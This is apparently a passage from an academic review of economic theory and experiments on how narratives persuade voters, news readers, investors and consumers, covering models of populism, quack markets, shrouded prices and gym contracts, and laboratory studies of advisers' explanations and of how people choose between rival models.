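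With more than two groups, the stories that succeed are about who is out of power. Suppose only a hawkish policy can keep a country safe. The Right opposes dovish policies, and two left-wing groups oppose hawkish ones. The Centre accepts either but finds dovish policies more appealing. In one equilibrium, again with illustrative figures, the Centre and Right pursue a hawkish policy 40% of the time. A dovish coalition of the Centre and both left-wing groups would have an appeal of 5, and a story about outside forces would imply a 40% chance of security. Dropping one left-wing group reduces the appeal to 4. But that group is absent from every hawkish government and only some of the dovish ones, so the story "we are safe when they are out of power" implies a 50% chance. Support, which is appeal multiplied by the implied chance of security, is 2 in both cases, so the stronger story fully makes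 up for the lost supporters.

As a result, each left-wing group sometimes governs with the Centre and attributes security to the other's absence, although both want the same policy. Eliaz and colleagues show that dividing society into more separately represented groups allows more of these stories and can make governments choose the effective policy less often.

A direct comparison of policies and results would contradict these stories, as it would the foreign-policy stories. Eliaz and colleagues illustrate rival stories with quotations from press reports on US inflation, in which some people blamed government spending, others supply problems and others simply the party in power. The quotations show that all three kinds of story exist, but they were not a systematic sample. A better test would check whether parties talk more about who governs when they adopt a rival's unsuccessful policy,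 and whether stories of exclusion are more common in countries with more parties.

### News that offers hope

A news outlet can choose both what to report and how to explain it. In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2025) assume that people follow outlets that make their prospects look good, so an outlet maximises its readers' anticipatory utility. A reader's outcomes depend on their own actions and on outside conditions. The outlet can offer the true story, which includes both causes, or leave out one or both. An *empowering* story includes only actions, and a *fatalistic* one includes only conditions.

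If the outlet has to tell the true story, it does best by reporting everything accurately. Readers who understand how it reports cannot expect more on average than they actually get, and better information helps them get more. Slanted news therefore attracts these readers only if it comes with a false story.

Eliaz and Spiegler's main example is an aspiring entrepreneur who is deciding whether to invest in developing a product. Being first to develop it sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't, and it is harder to be first when it pays. For illustration, suppose each case is equally likely, investing costs 20, and the prize is worth 100 or nothing. An investor has a 40% chance of being first when the prize is valuable and an 85% chance when it is worthless. The slanted outlet always reports good conditions correctly but also reports half of the bad ones as good. The table shows what readers expect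 to gain, on average:

| | Accurate reports | Slanted reports |
|---|---|---|
| True story | 10 | 5 |
| Empowering story | 10 | 12.5 |

Slanted reports and the false story raise a reader's hopes only in combination. The slanted reports lead some people to invest when the prize is worthless and being first is easy, so 55% of all investors succeed. A reader who believes the false story, that success depends only on effort, thinks he has a 55% chance of winning a valuable prize when his true chance is 40%. He therefore expects a payoff of 12.5, but on average he gets 5.

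If readers differ in their costs, each group's behaviour also changes the record from which the others learn. A single platform serving all readers would offer low-cost readers an empowering story with slanted news, a middle group the truth with better information, and high-cost readers a fatalistic story in which actions don't matter. In some cases the middle group disappears. Then no one receives any information, and readers act in opposite ways only because they believe different stories. Competition between many small outlets eliminates the empowering story in this example and can make reporting more accurate, but the fatalistic story remains.

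The assumption about hope fits sports coverage and business success stories better than it fits the large amount of news that alarms people without offering a remedy. The theory predicts that outlets that exaggerate business opportunities will also put more weight on personal effort as the cause of success. Researchers could test this by coding articles for both content and explanation.

### Simple models and rival ideologies

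Voters can also keep returning to a false model that nobody designed to mislead them. In *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism*, Levy, Razin and Young (2022) trace the swings between populist and mainstream government to such a model, which omits some of the policies that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that policing and youth programmes each reduce crime by one point per unit of spending, and that the mainstream party always expands both by equal amounts. Voters who think only policing matters see crime fall by two points for each extra unit of policing, and credit policing with the whole drop.

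Once in power, they expand policing far more than anyone else would, but without the youth programmes, so they get one point per unit instead of two. When the mainstream party returns, it expands both policies together again, which restores the correlation that misled them. Levy and colleagues prove that such cycles must occur in their theory. The simple model never disappears, because competent government keeps producing misleading evidence for it.

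In *Ideological Competition*, Izzo, Martin and Callander (2023) let political parties design the models, which they call ideologies. The parties have no more information than voters, but only they develop these models. Voters adopt whichever one best explains what they have observed, and then want the policies it implies. The parties always propose different models, and they disagree even about features of the world unrelated to policy. This differs from Schwartzstein and Sunderam's result that opposing persuaders both end up calling the past inevitable. Izzo and colleagues also find that parties' models of policy diverge more when past policies were less extreme. A plausible reason is that moderate policies provide little evidence about the effects of extreme ones.

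Both theories suggest that moderate government can prepare the way for more radical ideas, so the timing of populist election wins would not distinguish between them. Researchers could test Levy and colleagues' explanation by repeatedly asking populist voters how well they think their favoured policies work. Their estimates should rise while the mainstream party governs and fall while their own party does. Party manifestos would be a better test of Izzo and colleagues' theory, since the parties' explanations should move further apart after periods of moderate government.

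## Theory and market evidence: firms that profit from customers' predictable mistakes

Unlike parties and news outlets, which need an audience to accept their stories, a firm can often profit without telling one, because its customers already have a wrong model and will apply it to the prices, rules and records they see. The firm identifies the mistake, works out what customers will believe after seeing the data, and chooses terms that look better under that belief than they are. It profits from the difference between what customers expect and what they get, without having to tell them anything false.

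### Useless cures and lucky forecasts

*The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) analyses a market in which healers sell treatments that don't affect patients' chances of recovery. Patients don't know this, and they judge a treatment by anecdote, as if a single case showed whether it works.

Suppose two healers compete to sell worthless treatments, and 30% of patients recover with or without treatment. If each patient hears one story about each healer's treatment, 49% of patients (0.7 × 0.7) hear of no success and 51% hear of at least one. If each patient also hears about someone who did nothing, a treatment looks worth buying only when that person stayed ill. That reduces the share of possible buyers to 36% (0.7 × 51%).

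Let recovery be worth $100. A lone healer charges the full $100, because his customers think they are buying a certain cure. With two healers, one who charges $100 sells only to patients who have heard nothing good about his rival. He could also win patients who have heard good things about both by charging slightly less than the rival, but the rival can do the same. Once prices are low enough, it pays to go back to $100 and serve only the patients who see no alternative. No fixed price is stable, so in equilibrium each healer varies his price at random, and every price he uses earns him as much on average as $100 would. With *n* healers, each therefore earns, per patient in the market,

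$100 × 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ

The 0.3 is the chance that the patient heard of a success with his treatment, and 0.7ⁿ is the chance that the stories about the other treatments and about doing nothing were all failures. Since the treatments are useless, whatever the healers earn together is also what patients lose:

| Healers | Patients who buy | Average price paid | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
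| 1 | 21% | $100 | $21 |
| 2 | 36% | $82 | $29 |
| 3 | 46% | $67 | $31 |
| 5 | 58% | $43 | $25 |
| 10 | 68% | $12 | $8 |

New healers lower the price, but they also bring new success stories, which attract patients who would otherwise have stayed at home. When there are few healers, the second effect is larger, so competition makes patients worse off. The loss also depends on how many patients recover. With two healers, it is $29 if 30% recover, but only $9 if 5% do and $2 if 90% do. The loss is smaller at low recovery rates because there are few success stories, and at high rates because there are also many stories about people who recovered without doing anything.

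The model applies even if healers believe their useless treatments work, because they can find the best price by trial and error. A thriving trade in bad medicine therefore doesn't prove that anyone set out to exploit patients.

Sellers who can choose how their products differ may avoid price competition for longer. Spiegler's (2017) lecture slides, *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, consider forecasters who guess the winners of horse races. A customer remembers one race and hires the cheapest forecaster who got it right, unless his own guess was right too. If there are ten horses and no more than ten forecasters, the forecasters back different horses in almost every race, and each charges the full value of a correct prediction. The price falls to zero only when there are twenty or more forecasters, so that every horse has at least two backers. Even then, there is another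 equilibrium in which the forecasters guess at random and still make money. Spiegler suggests that the model may apply to active fund managers, whose clients also tend to remember who was right.

### Auctions with incomplete records

Sellers can also influence customers' beliefs by deciding how much detail to publish about past sales. *Manipulative Auction Design* (Jehiel, 2010) studies bidders who know what an object is worth to them and estimate their rivals' bids from the record of earlier auctions.

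Suppose each auction in a long series has one new dealer and one new hobbyist. The object is worth about $100 to any dealer and about $20 to any hobbyist. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the seller gets about $20. A first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, also raises about $20 if dealers know what hobbyists usually bid, because a dealer has to bid only slightly more than that.

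Now the seller runs first-price auctions and publishes all past bids without revealing who made them. Half the bids are close to $20 and the other half, from dealers, are higher. Each new dealer treats his rival's bid as a random draw from this record. He thinks that a bid just above $20 would win half the time, for an expected gain of half of $80, or $40. A bid of $60 would also gain him $40, because it beats everything in the record. Dealers' bids end up spread between $20 and $60 and average about $45, which is what the seller now collects. (Jehiel's formula for this extreme case gives $40, but it leaves out part of the gain implied by his own theorem.)

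The dealer could have won each of these auctions with a bid of $21. But his higher bid enters the record, so the next dealer makes the same mistake, and the error sustains itself much as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Jehiel proves that with two bidders whose values follow different distributions, pooling the bids always raises more revenue than a second-price auction, and the object still goes to the person who values it most. With more bidders, pooling can raise less. If two dealers faced one hobbyist, a second-price auction would already raise nearly $100, and pooling would make the dealers underestimate the competition.

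The *optimal auction*, which Roger Myerson described in 1981, raises the most money possible from bidders who understand their rivals' behaviour. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, it raises about $42 on average. In Jehiel's model, a seller can raise more than this by mixing two auction formats and publishing the bids without saying which format they came from.

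An example shows how this works, using illustrative rules rather than Jehiel's. In nearly every auction, the seller uses the optimal format but first converts each bid *b* into 100 × (*b*/100)⁹. Someone who values the object at $50 then has to bid about $93 for it to count as $50. Bidders know this and bid accordingly, so the record fills up with high bids. Occasionally the seller holds an ordinary first-price auction. A bidder who values the object at $80 would normally offer $40, but he judges from the record that $40 has almost no chance of winning, so he offers $72. These first-price auctions raise about $60 on average.

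The first-price auctions must be rare, because their lower bids also enter the record and would make it more realistic. Jehiel shows, under slightly stronger conditions, that accurate records always leave bidders some of the gains, provided they can refuse to pay more than the object is worth to them. He acknowledges that this two-format design doesn't clearly resemble any existing auction. The simpler kind of pooling is closer to real practice. He mentions eBay and treasury auctions, where bidders can see past bids but not what kind of bidder made them, and firms where employees competing for a promotion see earlier proposals but not the criteria that applied at the time.

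Averages can similarly mislead people who join a pyramid scheme. In *Multilevel marketing*, Antler (2023) shows that a company can exploit people with such coarse beliefs only if it charges a licence fee and pays members commission on both their own recruits and the people those recruits bring in.

A simplified example, which is not Antler's, suggests why one level of commission is not enough. Ten people each pay $100 to join, and one of them recruited the other nine, so members recruit 0.9 people on average. A newcomer who expects to do as well as the average member will join only if the commission is at least $111 per recruit. At that rate, the company pays out all the money it takes in. If it instead pays $60 for each recruit and $60 for each recruit's recruit, the newcomer expects 0.9 direct recruits and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 indirect ones, worth $103 in total, and joins. But the nine late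 members recruited nobody, so the company never pays the second commission. It takes in $1,000 and pays out $540. The newcomer's estimate of his direct recruits is right on average, but he wrongly assumes that they will be average recruiters too.

### Customers who misjudge their own behaviour

Other customers are wrong about what they will do. Suppose a man expects to go to the gym ten times a month but goes four times. If the gym cuts its price per visit by $10, he expects to save $100 a month and will accept a monthly fee up to $100 higher. The gym loses $40 in visit fees, so it gains up to $60. With tempting products such as credit, customers underestimate their use, and the firm does better with a low fee up front and a high price later.

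Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier developed this theory in 2004. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) summarises it as predicting that firms set the price per use below cost for goods that people use too little and above cost for goods they use too much. Competition doesn't reverse either prediction. But the same prices would also suit customers who understand themselves. Someone who knows he is lazy may want gym visits to be free so that he will go. To tell whether a flat fee exploits customers, one therefore also needs to know how often they expected to come and how often they came.

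*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) provides such evidence from three health clubs in New England, using billing and attendance records for 7,752 members over about three years. Members could pay by the month or by the year, or buy a ten-visit pass, which cost $100 at the two more expensive clubs. Those who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 per visit. Eighty per cent of the monthly members would have paid less for the same visits without a membership. On average they paid the club roughly $1,400, about $600 more than they needed to for the same visits. These figures cover members without an employer subsidy, about a seventh of the sample. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month but averaged 4.17.

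The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, in person or by written note. The annual contract cost two months' fees less and expired after a year. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond a year. Those who cancelled waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit. At $70 a month, that delay cost them about $160.

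DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, either about future self-control or about how easy it will be to fit in exercise and paperwork. Some members may dislike paying per visit, or may want a flat fee as a commitment to exercise, but neither motive explains why users predicted more than twice as many visits as they made. Forgetfulness explains the late cancellations but not the original choice of contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier also accept that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of the findings. The records therefore don't fully show whether customers were already mistaken when they arrived or became so during a sales pitch, although the over-prediction of visits suggests the former.

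A firm may not know which of its customers are naive, but it can let them sort themselves. In an example from Eliaz and Spiegler, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 for it. After one game, he will want to go on and will pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers two deals:

- every game costs $6;
- the first game is free, and ten more cost $49.99.

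A visitor who knows he will get hooked takes the first deal, because at $6 a game he will stop after one. A visitor who is sure he will play only once takes the free game, expecting to pay nothing, and then spends $49.99. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that in general the firm's profit rises with the customer's naivety, and that the most naive customers choose the deals that look cheapest given how they expect to behave. The relatively sophisticated customers all choose the same contract, which holds them to their original plan. A menu can therefore exploit naive customers even when it includes a fair option, because they don't choose it.

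### Hidden prices and the curse of debiasing

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a rival might not try to win these customers over by telling them what they are really paying. Shapiro had argued in 1995 that makers of equipment with expensive spare parts would compete by giving customers this information.

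In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. If guests ignore the extras when they book, competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $80, and the hotel breaks even. A rival could charge $100 for everything and run advertisements warning people about the extras. But a guest who has learned about them can avoid them with $10 worth of trouble, for example by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. Her stay at the first hotel then costs her $90 in total, so she has no reason to pay the rival $100. The advertisements help her, cost the first hotel money and bring the rival no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*. They extend it to mutual funds, where a company that taught Pat how little stock-picking achieves would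 lose him to a cheap index fund.

Whether hotels hide their prices depends on the share of naive guests. A hotel can charge $20 for extras and sell them only to naive guests, or charge $10 and sell them to everyone, since at that price avoiding them isn't worth the trouble. The high price brings in more if over half of guests are naive. In general, the naive share has to exceed

cost of avoiding the extra / highest price the firm can charge for it

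If avoiding the extras took $18 worth of trouble, the share would have to be above 90%, because informed guests would then find the high-priced hotel less of a bargain and an honest rival could attract them. Competition therefore protects customers least where well-informed ones can easily avoid the charge.

Gabaix and Laibson cite some evidence of customers who fit this description. In one survey, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a UK Treasury survey, about half of respondents knew nothing about the charges for common services at their own bank. Both surveys are over twenty years old. Ignorance of a price also doesn't by itself show that people failed to allow for it, since a buyer who doesn't know what ink costs may still assume it is expensive.

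### Do competition, experience and education help?

The health club industry is difficult to reconcile with the view that competition protects customers. Its ownership was among the least concentrated in the United States, and when DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 clubs around Boston, 82 offered a pay-per-visit option. Members could easily have found better terms, often at the same club. Competition may still have kept the clubs' profits down. In the hotel example, hotels earn nothing extra from naive guests because they use the added revenue to lower room prices, which benefits informed guests too. Low profits in an industry therefore don't show that its customers are protected from exploitation.

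Experience does help some customers. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have been with their bank. The gym records also contain signs of learning. Among annual members, average attendance was 27% higher in the second year, probably because those who rarely came let their contracts expire. Among monthly members, average attendance fell over time. Both groups could see how seldom they went, but only the annual members had to make a new decision to keep paying. So the firm can weaken the effect of experience by making renewal the default.

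The practice may also persist even when individual customers learn. Gabaix and Laibson point out that new naive customers keep arriving, that people forget small charges, and that firms invent new fees as customers learn about old ones. Experience helps the patients in Spiegler's model even less, because they can't observe what would have happened without the treatment.

Education by someone other than the seller avoids the curse of debiasing, but it can raise prices. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* concludes that when a government tells consumers which professionals are charlatans, the information drives the charlatans out but leaves consumers worse off, because the remaining professionals face less competition and raise their prices. That result is a poor guide to the market for quacks, however. The paper's consumers already pay less to allow for the risk of meeting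 a charlatan, while Spiegler's patients pay for a cure they wouldn't buy at any price if they understood it.

Patients do seem to want good treatment when they can identify it. In *Does the Market Reward Quality?*, Wagner, Banerjee and colleagues ran a choice experiment in India and found that patients were willing to pay more for correct diagnosis and treatment. Because such experiments describe the options to participants, this one shows what patients value but not whether they can recognise it in a clinic.

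Partial education can also hurt the people it doesn't reach. Gabaix and Laibson's formulas give the following prices for the hotel example, where an informed guest's total includes the $10 of trouble if she avoids the extras:

| Naive guests | Room | Extras | Naive guest's total | Informed guest's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $82 | $20 | $102 | $92 |
| 60% | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 |
| 40% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |

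A campaign that reduced the naive share from 90% to 60% would save each newly informed guest $4, but each guest who was still naive would pay $6 more, because fewer people would be buying the extras that subsidise the rooms. Hotels cut the price of extras only when the naive share falls below half, and naive guests then stop paying more than the others. A regulator could produce the prices in the last row by capping the price of extras at $10, without educating anybody. The cap would also have to cover new charges, because a hotel that could no longer profit from parking would have a reason to look for another charge that guests forget to ask about.

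## Laboratory experiments: do supplied explanations change beliefs?

The gym records could not fully show which mistakes customers brought with them and which ones sales staff may have talked them into. Experimenters can tell the two apart because they can give everyone the same facts and decide who hears which explanation. Barron and Fries did this in a series of online experiments based on Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, using a situation much like Pat's.

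### Ten years of results

An investor sees whether an imaginary company succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. The company changed its chief executive once, after year 2 and before year 9, and each chief executive has a fixed probability of success each year. The investor has to estimate the current chief executive's probability without knowing the previous one's or when the change happened.

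An adviser sees the same ten years and sends him three numbers: the old chief executive's last year, the old chief executive's probability of success, and the current chief executive's probability of success. Together they form a narrative in the sense of a likelihood function. Only the current chief executive's probability affects anyone's pay, so I call that number the claim and the other two the explanation.

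A third of advisers earn more the higher the investor's estimate is, a third earn more the lower it is, and a third earn more if it is accurate. The investor knows these proportions but not which kind of adviser he has. In 2022, Barron and Fries ran a version with 180 investors and 180 advisers in which the advisers also knew the true numbers. In 2023, they ran another with 360 new participants in which advisers knew no more than investors, and both sides knew this. Everyone played ten rounds.

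To measure fit, Barron and Fries divide the probability that an account gives to the ten results by the probability under the best-fitting account, which produces a score between 0 and 1. They don't have to average over a prior, because every account names exact probabilities. One of their example companies failed in years 1, 4 and 9 and succeeded in the others. The two slanted accounts below are illustrations and do not come from the paper:

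| Account | Old chief executive's last year | Old success rate | Current success rate (the claim) | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 4 | 50% | 83% | 1.00 |
| Optimistic | 4 | 50% | 95% | 0.58 |
| Pessimistic | 8 | 75% | 30% | 0.56 |

The same record can therefore support a claim of 95% or 30%, and both accounts fit it more than half as well as the best possible account. The pessimist dates the change of chief executive as late as the rules allow, leaving the current one with one failure and one success and crediting the good years to the previous one.

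### How far beliefs moved

In both versions, investors' estimates shifted in the direction their adviser wanted. The estimates were also further from the truth than with advisers who earned more for accuracy. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, Barron and Fries (2025) put the average persuasion with equally informed advisers at 4.8 percentage points.

This effect is small, but standard theories of communication predict none. In those theories, everyone draws the right conclusion from the data unaided, so an adviser with no extra data has nothing to add. But real investors may doubt their own reading of ten results, and one adviser in three was trying to help. It could be sensible for investors to give a second opinion some weight, so the shift alone doesn't show that they were gullible.

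The stakes were also small. The investor's chance of winning a £3.75 bonus fell with the square of his error, so being 15 percentage points off cost him about 8p on average in the round that counted. Evidence that Ambuehl and colleagues collected on people's errors suggests that larger stakes might not change much. A more serious limit is that adviser and investor had no relationship. Pat may have known his broker for years, which could make him trust her more or, if her tips have done badly, less. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because investors met anonymous advisers at random and learned nothing about their results until the end.

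### What the explanation adds to the claim

An investor who moves towards the adviser's number may be responding to the number alone. Barron and Fries tested this with another 360 investors, reusing messages from an earlier treatment. Half saw the number with its explanation, and the other half saw only the number. On average, the explanation made no difference to how close investors came to the adviser's number.

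The quality of the explanation did matter. Barron and Fries estimate that the worst possible explanation left investors about 3 points further from the claim than no explanation would have, while the best possible one brought them less than 1 point closer. An explanation helped only if it ranked in roughly the top fifth of those available. These estimates assume a straight-line relationship, and the 3-point figure is only marginally significant. But they suggest that in this setting a bad explanation hurts a claim more than a good one helps it. One possible reason is that an investor who hears only "95%" can look for his own explanation for it.

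After their first ten rounds, the 2023 participants played a further treatment that provides cleaner evidence on the effect of fit. Each investor received one account from a human adviser and one from a computer program, without knowing which was which, and had to choose the one whose claim was closer to the truth. In four of the five rounds, the program's claim was true, but its explanation either fitted the data as well as possible or was random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the program's explanation fitted well than when it was random. The data and the program's claim were the same in both cases, so its explanation must have caused the difference.

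This result is hard to reconcile with standard theory, because the explanation doesn't affect anyone's pay. Participants still had a sensible reason to pay attention to it. Barron and Fries had told them that the programs differed in skill, and a program that misdescribes the past may be bad at estimating the present. The result shows that people respond to fit, but not whether they treat fit as proof that an account is true or as a sign that its author is competent.

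Investors also followed fit much less strictly than the theory assumes. Barron and Fries estimate that raising the score of the human's account by 0.1 made investors only 3.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. Their formula implies that investors would choose an account with a score of zero over one with a perfect score about a fifth of the time. This weak response to fit matters for interpreting the remaining round, in which the program sent the true account in full and investors chose the human's account 49% of the time. The advisers' accounts were evidently about as convincing as the truth, but investors would have done just as well by choosing at random.

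An explanation can also influence people who reject the claim it supports. Barron and Fries found that investors' estimates depended more on results from the years after the date the adviser gave for the change, even after accounting for the extra weight people give to recent years. An investor might think 95% is far too high and still accept that the first four years are irrelevant.

### How advisers fitted their accounts to the data

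Advisers who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current chief executive's success rate and understated the previous one's. Those who wanted a low estimate did the opposite. Nobody paid them to say anything about the previous chief executive. The pattern makes sense if they expected investors to check the account against the record, because moving good years from one period to the other changes both success rates. About 30% of the accounts from advisers with a reason to mislead were true.

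When advisers knew the true numbers, they rarely sent success rates that exactly matched the record before and after their chosen date, but they did so far more often when they had only the data. Barron and Fries suggest that informed advisers worried that an exact match would look too good to be true, since ten random results seldom match the underlying probabilities exactly. A simpler explanation is that informed advisers started from the true numbers, while the others had to work theirs out from the record.

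In the treatment with the computer program, the human adviser saw the program's account before writing her own. When the program's fit score was 0.1 higher, hers was about 0.03 higher. Going from the worst possible rival account to the best also reduced the slant in misleading advisers' claims by about 5 percentage points, though this estimate is less precise. Both results match the theory, in which a better rival account limits how much an adviser can exaggerate. But an adviser can also learn from a well-fitting rival account where to put the change, so some of the improvement in her fit may be copying.

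These rivals always made the true claim, or very nearly the best case for it, so the experiment doesn't test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's prediction that persuaders with opposite aims will end up calling the past inevitable.

### Attempts to protect the investor

Barron and Fries tried three protections, each with 90 new investors and 90 new advisers:

- telling the investor what his adviser stood to gain;
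- asking him for his own account of the data before he saw hers;
- hiding the data from the adviser, so that she couldn't tailor her account to it.

They compared the results with the version in which advisers knew the truth. Without protection, investors whose advisers had a reason to mislead them missed the true probability by 15.3 percentage points on average. The table shows how much each protection changed that error:

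| Protection | All such advisers | When the adviser lied | When she told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing her incentives | −0.7 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| Own account first | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Hiding the data from her | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

None of the overall changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates are precise enough that a reduction of more than about 3 points is unlikely for any of them. Disclosure did make investors more sceptical, and their own estimates then depended much less on whether an adviser wanted a high number or a low one. But investors couldn't tell which of these advisers were lying, so they seem to have lost as much by distrusting the honest ones as they gained by distrusting the liars. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sceptical receiver has the same problem when he rejects a broker's correct account of a fund.

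The failure of the third protection is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which the persuader's power comes largely from choosing her model after seeing the data. Advisers who couldn't see the data still knew the true probabilities, so they could guess roughly what the record looked like. Investors may also care too little about fit to reject a worse-fitting lie very often.

All three tests gave the adviser private knowledge, so an investor who ignored her risked losing real information. He loses much less by ignoring an adviser who knows nothing extra, so disclosure might work better there. Barron and Fries registered an experiment on this in February 2025, with 720 participants in four groups. One group repeats the original version with equally informed advisers. In the other three, investors either give their own account first, learn their adviser's incentives, or are explicitly warned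 that some advisers may slant their messages and reminded that advisers have no additional information. The registration reports no results. The planned groups are large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in persuasion of 2.7 percentage points. Since persuasion was only 4.8 points to begin with, the experiment could easily miss a protection that reduced it by a third.

### Professional advice on video

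Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, used a more realistic sales pitch than three numbers. They wrote scripts with working financial advisers and filmed actors performing them. One video recommended low-cost, diversified index funds, and the other recommended active management and picking "hot" industries. Participants from the Boston area watched one of the two, chosen at random, in a university laboratory.

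The videos changed beliefs even among viewers who initially disagreed with them. Schoar and Sun scored beliefs from −4 (strongly in favour of active investing) to +4 (strongly in favour of index funds). The index-fund video moved supporters of active investing 3.4 points towards index funds, and the active-investing video moved supporters of index funds 1.6 points the other way. Viewers rated advice about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale when it contradicted their views.

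The videos also changed what participants chose. Each participant picked a portfolio and had a chance of winning $3,000 invested in it. Among people who had favoured active investing, seeing the index-fund video instead of the active one raised the share choosing an index fund by about 58 percentage points. Among people who had favoured index funds, seeing the active video instead raised the share choosing an active fund by 47 points. These effects are very large, but following bad advice cost little here because Schoar and Sun had paired each active fund with an index fund of about the same risk and return after fees.

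In Schoar and Sun's experiment, financial knowledge protected people much better than any of Barron and Fries's treatments did. Financially literate participants moved towards index funds after the index-fund video and did not respond to the video on active funds. Less literate participants responded about equally to both videos and rated all the advice about equally good. Schoar and Sun did not assign literacy at random, so people who score well may also differ in other ways. Still, the literate participants accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, whereas general suspicion led Barron and Fries's investors to discount both.

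Schoar and Sun also varied what the adviser said about her pay. Viewers moved 0.77 points further towards the recommendation when she said she earned a flat fee than when she said she earned commission. The difference was larger among less financially literate viewers, perhaps because they knew they couldn't judge the advice. As with disclosure in the other experiment, discounting a commissioned adviser helps viewers only when her advice is bad.

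The experiment shows that a video can cause these changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Each video combined a recommendation, an argument and supporting data. The data were all accurate, but viewers of each video saw a different selection of facts. The sessions also took place in 2012, and viewers today might start from different beliefs, because index funds and similar passive strategies grew from 13% of fund assets in 2005 to 46% in 2022. Batmanov and Galaty (2026), in *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, have registered an experiment to separate the effect of new information from that of a new interpretation.

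### Causal stories and lasting effects

Narratives in the sense of causal diagrams can also change beliefs. Kendall and Charles (2022) tested such narratives in *Causal Narratives*, and Barron and Fries report that the narratives influenced participants' beliefs. Kendall and Charles also studied how these narratives pass from one person to another when nobody has a motive to persuade. Their experiment had no self-interested adviser, but it supports the basic assumption of Eliaz and Spiegler's theory that a causal diagram can change what people conclude.

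Most of these experiments measure beliefs within minutes of the explanation, but a firm or a politician usually needs the effect to last longer. According to Barron and Fries, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), by Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, finds that people forget information more slowly when it comes in a story than as a bare statistic. If that holds for sales pitches, a client may remember a story about a brilliant fund manager after forgetting the figures that put it in perspective. However, the study compares forms of information, and a vivid anecdote need not contain a model of how the data arose. Barron and Fries also cite work by Liu and Zhang, who found that a first exposure to a narrative can change beliefs persistently.

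An explanation can also mislead people as new data arrive. On his research page, Fries describes an experiment he ran with Tony Fan in which some participants received other people's accounts of the data, all of which fitted it well. These participants formed more extreme beliefs, overreacted more to recent results and changed their minds more sharply over time than participants who saw no such account. This is probably because the best-fitting account of a short record treats some of its chance patterns as real.

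People who have already acted on one account are harder to persuade. Fries describes another experiment, conducted with Barron, in which participants wrote their own account of a company's record and some then chose to bet on its success or failure. Those who bet were sceptical of an adviser whose account contradicted their choice, but they were more willing to change their minds when the adviser's account fitted the data very well.

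## Laboratory experiments: how people choose between rival explanations

When an adviser supplies an explanation, people may be judging the adviser as well as the explanation. Two more recent experiments avoided this problem by giving participants a pair of rival models that nobody had designed to mislead them. The results bear on whether people choose a model because it fits the data, because it is more hopeful, or for neither reason.

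### What each rule predicts

Suppose there are two bags, A and B, with six balls in each. A coin toss decides which of two robots fills them:

| | Bag A | Bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 purple, 5 orange | 3 purple, 3 orange |
| Robot 2 | 5 purple, 1 orange | 1 purple, 5 orange |

A second coin toss picks a bag, and a purple ball comes out of it. If Robot 1 filled the bags, the chance that this is bag A is 25%. If Robot 2 did, it is 83%. Each robot represents a model, meaning a likelihood function. Robot 1's fit to a purple ball is 33% and Robot 2's is 50%.

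Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver keeps only the better-fitting model, Robot 2, and answers 83%. A Bayesian uses both models, weighted by their probabilities. Given the purple ball, Robot 2 has a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33) = 60%, so the Bayesian answers 0.60 × 83% + 0.40 × 25% = 60%. Someone who forgot that the ball is also evidence about the robots would weight them equally and answer 54%.

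Hope makes a prediction only if the person has something to gain. If she wins a prize when the bag is A, she prefers Robot 2, just as someone choosing by fit would. If the prize is for bag B, she prefers Robot 1 and puts the chance of A at only 25%. The table gives the answers for both colours:

| Rule | Chance of bag A after purple | Chance of bag A after orange |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 83% | 63% |
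| Bayesian average | 60% | 43% |
| Equal weights | 54% | 40% |
| Hope, with a prize for A | 83% | 63% |
| Hope, with a prize for B | 25% | 17% |

### The weight people give each model

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, used these robots as one of five pairs in an online experiment with 300 US participants. They told participants the correct answer under each robot (25% and 83% after a purple ball), so the only remaining task was to combine the two. A guess then reveals how much weight a participant gave the better-fitting model:

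weight = (guess − worse-fitting model's answer) / (better-fitting model's answer − worse-fitting model's answer)

A guess of 60% in the example means a weight of 0.6, and a guess of 83% means a weight of 1. Each participant made seven guesses, with a chance of a $2 bonus for accuracy. The table counts a guess as following a rule if it came within 2 percentage points of the rule's answer:

| Rule | Share of guesses | Participants who used it in most rounds |
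|---|---|---|
| One model only | 46% | 44% |
| Equal weights | 18% | 12% |
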